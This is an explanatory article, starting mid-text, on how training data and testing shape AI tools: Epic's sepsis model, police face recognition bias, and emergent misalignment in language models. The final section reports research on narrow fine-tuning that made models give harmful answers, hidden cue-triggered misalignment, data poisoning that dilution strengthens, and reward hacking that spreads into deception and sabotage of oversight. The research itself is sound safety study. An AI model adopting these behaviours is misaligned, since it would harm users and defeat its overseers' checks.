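| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and its performance fell only slightly when the researchers discarded predictions made after clinicians had acted.

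Each hospital has to run its own test of the model, called local validation, because the same threshold gives different results at different hospitals. Epic has recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating the new version. At Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60 per cent of cases, and at Emory it would catch more, with more false alarms. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins on a ward, where patients often have more complicated illnesses. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version also varied, doing worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

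The figure of 60 per cent also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. With those cases included, the model caught about 42 per cent.

Both the new version and this study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. In practice, an infection counts as suspected when clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis clinicians never treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, much like the women in Suresh and Guttag's example whose heart attacks doctors might have overlooked. The test can show whether the model flags patients before doctors place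 these orders, but not whether it finds patients they would miss altogether.

### False alarms at one hospital

Michigan had 32,642 encounters in the four months of the study, 1,345 with sepsis and 31,297 without. At 60 per cent sensitivity, the model catches 807 cases and misses 538. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, is 83 per cent, so it wrongly flags the other 17 per cent, or about 5,320 people. The positive predictive value is then

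807 / (807 + 5,320) = 13 per cent.

This comes to about 50 flagged patients a day, of whom about 7 have sepsis. Most of the false alarms arise because sepsis is uncommon. In a ward where one patient in five had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 47 per cent.

The calculation counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient had 93 scores. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Wong and colleagues found that staff at Michigan would have to handle or silence about 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. At the other three systems, the number was between 21 and 26.

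Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual way of evaluating such models overstates their performance. Evaluators often take the highest score in the hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This leaves out false alarms that came too early in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also usually have short stays, which give the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm. At three hospitals near Boston, this method gave the second version an AUROC of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead judged each hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

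Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to relieve overloaded staff, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later alert that mattered. These hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, which may partly explain the low figures. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

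### A silent trial with three definitions of sepsis

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, before the group decided whether to use it. They first trained a local copy on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The software stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them, so treatment continued as usual. Afterwards, they used the records to work out who had developed sepsis and when, checked a random sample of 35 patients by hand, and compared the results with the stored scores.

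They did this for three commonly used definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual one in clinical research, SEP-1 is the basis for US hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event is used in public health to track how common sepsis is.

| Definition | What marks the onset | Median time from arrival to onset | Cases among 198,494 encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 5.8 hours | 2,366 | 0.94 |
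| Sepsis-3 | A culture or antibiotics | 4.1 hours | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | A culture, antibiotics or organ dysfunction | 1.7 hours | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and the scores are the same in every row. A hospital or a vendor could honestly report any of the three AUROCs. The model did best on a definition it had not been trained on. The AUROC rises with the time from arrival to onset, plausibly because a later onset leaves more time for evidence to accumulate, including evidence of what doctors are doing.

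Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test. Discarding predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics changed the AUROC little under any definition of sepsis, but discarding those made after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75 for Sepsis-3. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, which seems too strong given the lactate result.

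The trial let hospital managers forecast the model's detection rate and alert workload before any nurse had to deal with an alert. With a threshold of 9, the model would catch 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases, but it would flag 21 per cent of all encounters, and only 11 per cent of those flagged would have sepsis.

Silent trials can also expose plain technical faults. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data but 0.50 in a silent trial on new patients, where it classified every kidney as blocked. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team had suspected differences between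 the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. A retrained model reached 0.91 in another silent trial.

Hospitals don't yet have an agreed way to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians found at the bedside. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants silent trials to be compulsory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

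### Why a silent trial cannot show that alerts help

In a silent trial nobody acts on the scores, so the trial can't measure what happens when people do. An alert helps only if it reaches someone who can act, arrives before they would have acted anyway, and leads them to do the right thing. It could also lead to needless antibiotics or take a nurse away from a sicker patient.

Even the warning time is hard to interpret. At Mass General Brigham, the model crossed its threshold a median of 3.4 hours before the onset of Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. Their answers averaged 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. If that is typical, many of the model's early warnings would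 come after treatment should have started. But the study used only eight written cases, and doctors reading a case description don't have a full ward to look after at the same time.

Silent trials have one advantage over studies of a model in use, which is that the model's alerts can't affect which patients count as having sepsis. When doctors can see an alert, it may prompt them to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a Sepsis-3 case. The model then appears to have been right partly because it raised the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which is some reassurance. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts.

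### What happened to patients

The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial of the first version at MetroHealth in Cleveland, between August and December 2019. The main analysis covered 598 emergency patients with sepsis. Staff saw the alerts for 285 of them. For the other 313, the software recorded the time of each alert but did not show it, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. In the 28 days after arrival, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other group, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review.

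One reason the model could help patients in Cleveland despite its poor record at Michigan may be that it predicted better in Cleveland. Dutta and colleagues cite a later evaluation in a safety-net hospital's emergency department, where the first version had an AUROC of 0.77. Another reason may be that each alert also went to an emergency pharmacist. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* describes how the pharmacist reviewed the patient's chart, talked to the doctor and, if they suspected sepsis, sped up the blood tests and antibiotics. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director likewise called the result "people, process and technology working in concert". The trial cannot separate the model's contribution from the pharmacists'. It also ended early because the results looked good, and trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate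 the benefit.

Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reported another study, a retrospective analysis of emergency patients, in which Epic's model did not change how soon people with sepsis got antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues think their results help explain this, since an alert that comes after the doctor's decision can't speed it up.

Two before-and-after studies had more favourable results, but both are hard to interpret. One found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first version of the model. Dutta and colleagues caution that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who watch more closely for sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve.

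The other, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared 86,884 hospital encounters before clinicians could see the sepsis model's scores with 14,254 afterwards. In the later period 1.21 per cent of patients died, whereas a statistical model trained on the earlier period predicted 1.82 per cent. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, at 43.5 against 47.0 per cent, which is encouraging because false alarms could have raised it. But the drop in deaths is suspiciously large. It equals a third of the hospital's expected deaths, and sepsis is involved in only about a third of US hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. Something else probably changed as well. For example, the later period ran only from late August to late December 2024, while the earlier one included a whole winter.

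## Face recognition and who is in the data

Labels caused most of the trouble in the two hospital cases. In face recognition, the labels are usually correct because developers know which photographs show the same person. Problems more often come from whose photographs are in the data, which Suresh and Guttag list as representation bias.

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. Developers train it on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person get a high score and pictures of different people get a low one. A passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport, which is a one-to-one comparison. Police mostly run one-to-many searches, in which the software compares a picture of an unknown person, the probe, with every face in a database.

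### How a gap in the data raises error and then hides it

If the training photographs include few Black women, the model gets little practice at telling Black women apart. Their templates end up close together, so two different women can get a high similarity score. Training does little to correct this because it reduces the average error across all the photographs. When a group makes up 5 per cent of the photographs, cutting its error rate by 20 percentage points lowers the average by only one point.

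A test set with the same gap then conceals the problem. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 photographs, with these invented results:

| | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| Smaller group | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall figure is an average weighted by each group's share of the test set, so a model that got everyone in the smaller group wrong and everyone else right would also score 95 per cent. On a test set with 500 photographs from each group, the model in the table would score about 78 per cent.

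Publishing results by group helps only if each group is large enough. With 50 photographs in a group, a measured rate of 60 per cent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

### Gender Shades and the benchmarks of 2018

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person, but both rely on models trained on faces.

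They first classified the people in two benchmarks then in use, using dermatologists' six-point scale of skin types. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2 per cent of Adience. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A and 7.4 per cent of Adience.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women with darker skin made up 21.3 per cent of it. Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8 per cent of these women, Face++'s 34.5 per cent and IBM's 34.7 per cent. For men with lighter skin, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8 per cent. Microsoft's product was 93.7 per cent accurate overall. With the same error rate for each group, it would have been about 97.8 per cent accurate on a test set with IJB-A's mix of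 people.

Microsoft and IBM replied that they were improving their products, and Face++ did not reply. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for women with darker skin had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17.0 per cent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent. The retest used the same photographs, so the first three companies may have tuned their products to those images, but the contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public criticism had an effect. In 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon halted sales of the technology to US police.

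The original study was done without access to the companies' training data, so it could show that the benchmarks hid the errors but not that faces missing from that data had caused them.

### What US government tests add

In a 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that training data is a cause, although the study was not designed to establish causes. The algorithms differed widely, and the most equitable were among the most accurate.

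NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025, tracks how rates of false positives and false negatives vary by age, sex and race. It attributes false positives mainly to similarity between faces, and it also lists under-representation in training images as a cause of error.

Accuracy has kept improving. In slides covering algorithms from one Denver developer between 2017 and 2026, NIST describes "broad durable gains" in avoiding false rejections, measured at a setting that allows one false match in a million comparisons. It also warns of the risk of using a legacy algorithm. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many benchmark. A police force could not learn from that headline how often its own searches would wrongly identify a Black woman.

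### The software UK police had used for years

UK police search about 19 million custody photographs, taken when people are detained, through the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), face search was added in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, and it now handles around 25,000 searches a month. Wilding's *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026) dates the launch to spring 2014 and reports 3,360 searches that year and 85,000 in 2022. The upgraded software, made by Cognitec, had been in use for about four years when the government published an independent test of it in December 2025.

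The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reported the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. Nearly all of these images were real custody photographs, and they showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

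The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches, and with no minimum score the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. But without a minimum score, a search for someone who is not in the database also returns a list of faces, all wrong. Users therefore set a match threshold, the similarity score a face must reach to appear in the results. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the database. The table gives the percentage of these searches that still returned at least one face, by the volunteer's group.

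| Threshold | Right person found when in the database | False positives: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

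At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, which was 0.1 per cent. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was less than five times as high (71.6 against 14.9 per cent), but far more searches went wrong. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless the threshold is also given. Black men had a rate of only 0.4 per cent at 0.80, so a single figure for all Black people would have hidden most of the problem.

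A false match directly affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated that if the probes had the same mix of people as police arrests, Black women would be 9 per cent of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70, although they are only about 1 per cent of arrests.

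The choice of whom to search for also affects who is falsely matched. With the same software and threshold, Black men would be 5 per cent of the false top matches if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the national census, and 16 per cent if they had the same mix as arrests.

These rates may not hold in police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clearer than security camera footage, and the real database is about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

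### Who chooses the threshold

The same threshold can produce different false positive rates for different groups. At a threshold of 0.75, the false positive rate for white people is 2.4 per cent, while the rate for Black women is four times as high even at the stricter 0.80. The rates differ because pictures of two different Black women tend to get higher similarity scores than pictures of two different white people. A threshold above nearly all of those scores produces almost no false positives for anyone, but lowering it produces false positives for some groups well before others.

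At a strict threshold of 0.90, the software found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3 per cent of the white ones and 86.9 per cent of the Black ones. This setting shifts the disparity from false matches to missed ones, which helps innocent people but harms victims whose attackers go unidentified.

Developers report accuracy for conditions they or a tester have chosen, and the customer then picks a setting. The Home Office said that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where there was a match to find, and that in "a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to include some groups incorrectly. Neither the Home Office nor the police would disclose the threshold used. In the laboratory's table, the software found 97.4 per cent of matches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80, so the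 operational setting was probably 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

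The complaint deserves some weight, since a search that returns nothing can't help solve a crime. But on the laboratory's photographs, raising the match threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8 per cent of correct matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their results. Either most of the lost leads were false, or true matches score much lower on real crime footage. Both explanations are plausible, and the council could have tested them by checking a sample of the lost leads against case outcomes.

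### What happened after the findings

The Home Office received initial findings in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias in October, and the final report arrived in April 2025, according to Jones's *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister. The findings became public only in December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only the week before publication, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

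Testing could have found the fault much earlier, because the laboratory could test the software with volunteers and existing custody photographs, without running any real investigations. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022, the year after the upgrade, had found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Those tests also found a sevenfold rise in correct matches, which helps explain why forces were keen to keep using the tool.

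The Home Office and the police relied on human review as the safeguard. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at every possible match, and the result counts as intelligence, not evidence. The laboratory did not test this step. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary more than 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, and kept him in a cell for 10 hours. Wilding reports that Thames Valley Police later wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves, which would mean that human review failed too. South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom they had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd in a list of suggested matches.

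The government asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected people. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the resulting report, published that November. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted without making enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of the tool, which would make it hard to count the people it had harmed.

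A replacement algorithm should reach police forces in 2027. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government also promised a law on police use of face recognition, compulsory independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek injunctions against forces that break the rules.

### Better accuracy and acceptable use

Defenders of the technology can fairly say that better data and testing have narrowed the gaps. The products tested in *Gender Shades* improved within months, NIST has recorded years of progress, and the UK is replacing an algorithm that performed poorly.

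However, the Home Office's claims for the replacement have grown. In December 2025 it said the algorithm could run at settings with "no significant demographic variation", and by November 2026 it was calling it "without bias". A test that finds no significant variation doesn't prove there is none. At a setting of 0.85, the old software wrongly returned a face in 1.2 per cent of searches for Black women and in none for white women, but the laboratory considered the variation too small to assess as statistically significant. Only 60 of its volunteers were Black women. The old software could also run at settings without significant variation in false positives, but forces chose not to use them.

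Others object to police face recognition however accurate it becomes. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the long-held view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. Wilding argues that a perfect system of cameras in every public space would repeatedly check everyone for guilt. The Home Office points to the benefits, including 173 arrests during a six-month trial of fixed live cameras in Croydon, some of people wanted for rape or kidnap.

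This disagreement is about how much surveillance people should accept in return for more arrests, and about who belongs in the database, so more testing cannot settle it. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge, but in 2021 the biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely. Choudhury says police photographed him in 2021, after he was attacked on a night out and they mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the picture.

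## Language models that changed broadly after training on narrow data

The systems described so far each did one job, so a tester who suspected a fault knew roughly where to look. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about almost anything, and training one on a narrow subject can change its answers on subjects the training did not cover.

Developers first train the large language model behind a chatbot to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often requests paired with the desired answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like those in the examples more probable. The model uses the same weights for every request, so fine-tuning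 can also change its answers on subjects the examples don't cover.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new coding requests, as the researchers expected.

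They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each question, used GPT-4o to score them for harm, and filtered out incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Answers from models fine-tuned in this way included a recommendation to hire a hitman, given to a user who was tired of her husband, and a claim that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

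Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so coding examples alone were not responsible. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either. That model complied when asked for something harmful, whereas the insecure-code model usually refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

The third control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Unlike supplying flawed code for a security lesson, slipping a flaw into code for someone who wanted a working program looks like sabotage.

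Giving a legitimate reason in the training examples greatly reduces the effect but does not always remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples and found almost no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. When they worded the questions as if a teacher were preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of the answers were harmful on average. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, as did GPT-4o trained on the educational examples (0.3 per cent).

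### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a similar model on 6,000 insecure examples whose requests contained a special string and 6,000 secure examples whose requests did not. The model gave misaligned answers only when the string was present.

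A model can learn to give harmful answers in response to a cue that nobody planted deliberately. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, and some of these were about things other than poisonous food. None of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a road trip.

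Repeating the test questions reduces random error, but the measured rate will still be zero if none of them contains the cue that triggers the behaviour. A developer can at least copy the topics, formats and phrases of its own training data into the test, while an outside tester who has not seen the data has to guess which cues to include.

### Why narrow training might spread

The best-developed explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million "features", patterns that each tend to accompany a certain kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad examples. They then added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused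 harmful answers, and subtracted the strongest ones from the fine-tuned models to see whether the harmful answers stopped.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their account, pretraining text teaches the model to imitate many characters, including villains. Strengthening a villain makes the bad code that training rewards more probable, but it also makes the villain's other behavior more probable.

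The researchers changed the features and saw the behaviour change, which is better evidence than a correlation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. When they traced the features back to web documents, they found stories of villains and domination. The explanation is still incomplete, because models fine-tuned on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature in Wang and colleagues' study reproduced any of these patterns.

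The persona account doesn't explain why training settles on a general villain when it could teach bad code and nothing else. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn the narrow behaviour, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the same work, describes how to force the narrow one. Instead of minimising only the error on the bad medical examples, training minimises

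error on the medical examples + λ × change in behaviour on other subjects,

where λ sets how heavily changes elsewhere count. This produced a model that gave bad medical advice and answered other questions normally. Ordinary fine-tuning has no second term.

Another possible explanation is that any unusual fine-tuning damages the earlier safety training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on unpopular tastes in art and, separately, on crude toilet-related material. Neither dataset was malicious, but 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. They argue that studies should measure this baseline before attributing misalignment to a persona. That seems right for low rates, but damage to safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found the effect just as strong in a version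 of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had only been pretrained.

### Other harmful data, and data that look harmless

The effect also occurs with data other than code. Wang and colleagues produced it with wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder to spot when cleaning a data set.

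They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives a score for each. When the scores favoured wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned, although this training used only its own answers. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues report that removing a model's refusals in one narrow area can have a similar result. This seems hard to reconcile with Betley and colleagues' finding that training for compliance did not.

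Some of the data would pass any ordinary check for harmful content. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a fresh copy on the numbers without the instruction. Numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often, but the data contained no harmful advice. The new model still gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data. Tan and colleagues got some misalignment from GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but training it on popular tastes had no such effect. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can pick up violent tendencies from training data generated by another model, even when the data never mentions violence.

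### Cases from realistic training

All these researchers chose or built their data to be consistently bad or odd. Ordinary training data is more mixed, and the evidence that it changes models broadly is weaker. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In the same study, training a model to cheat on real programming tasks did not make it broadly misaligned on the main test, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

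Dubiński and colleagues summarise work by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that found a stronger effect in a realistic reinforcement-learning set-up. Models that learned to exploit loopholes in their tasks became misaligned more widely. Safety training on chat-style requests then eliminated the misalignment on chat-style tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks.

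The clearest case in a commercial product is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that style unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread beyond that personality, as mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it, although only Nerdy answers earned the reward.

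Some of the models' output then went into later fine-tuning data, creating a feedback loop, and GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, used the words even more than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company also had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the words.

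### Filtering, adding and reframing data

Filtering out bad examples helps, and the filtering may not have to be perfect. In data sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues first saw misalignment when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. However, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent bad data, when the ordinary test still detected no misalignment. Later training on good data also looked very effective. After 35 steps of four secure-code examples each, a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent.

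Dubiński and colleagues repeated such tests with cues from the training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

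In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python code. Mixing in good data mostly hid the problem, but training on good data afterwards removed nearly all of it.

Quick repairs to misaligned models can seem more durable than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 good examples seemed to realign a model and stop more bad data from misaligning it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

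Adding clean data can also make a model more misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating that all began with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. When the trained model was given that instruction, 7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they diluted the cheating examples with clean data to a fifth of the total, the rate rose to 16 per cent.

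They explain this with a regression model, which in simplified form is

strength of the bad trait = *a* × task + *b* × cue,

where "task" and "cue" are 1 when present and 0 otherwise. If every example contains both, training requires only that *a* + *b* = 1, and it tends to put the weight on *a*. The cue then has no effect on unrelated questions. Clean examples contain the task without the cue or the trait, so they force *a* to 0 and *b* to 1, and the cue now brings out the trait anywhere. A filter that judges each data set separately would miss this.

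Inoculation prompting applies the lesson of the educational control by reframing the training examples. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples and leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the instruction already makes the bad answers likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Anthropic reported that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and has begun using it to train Claude. However, the instruction can become a cue for the unwanted behaviour. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought that behaviour back.

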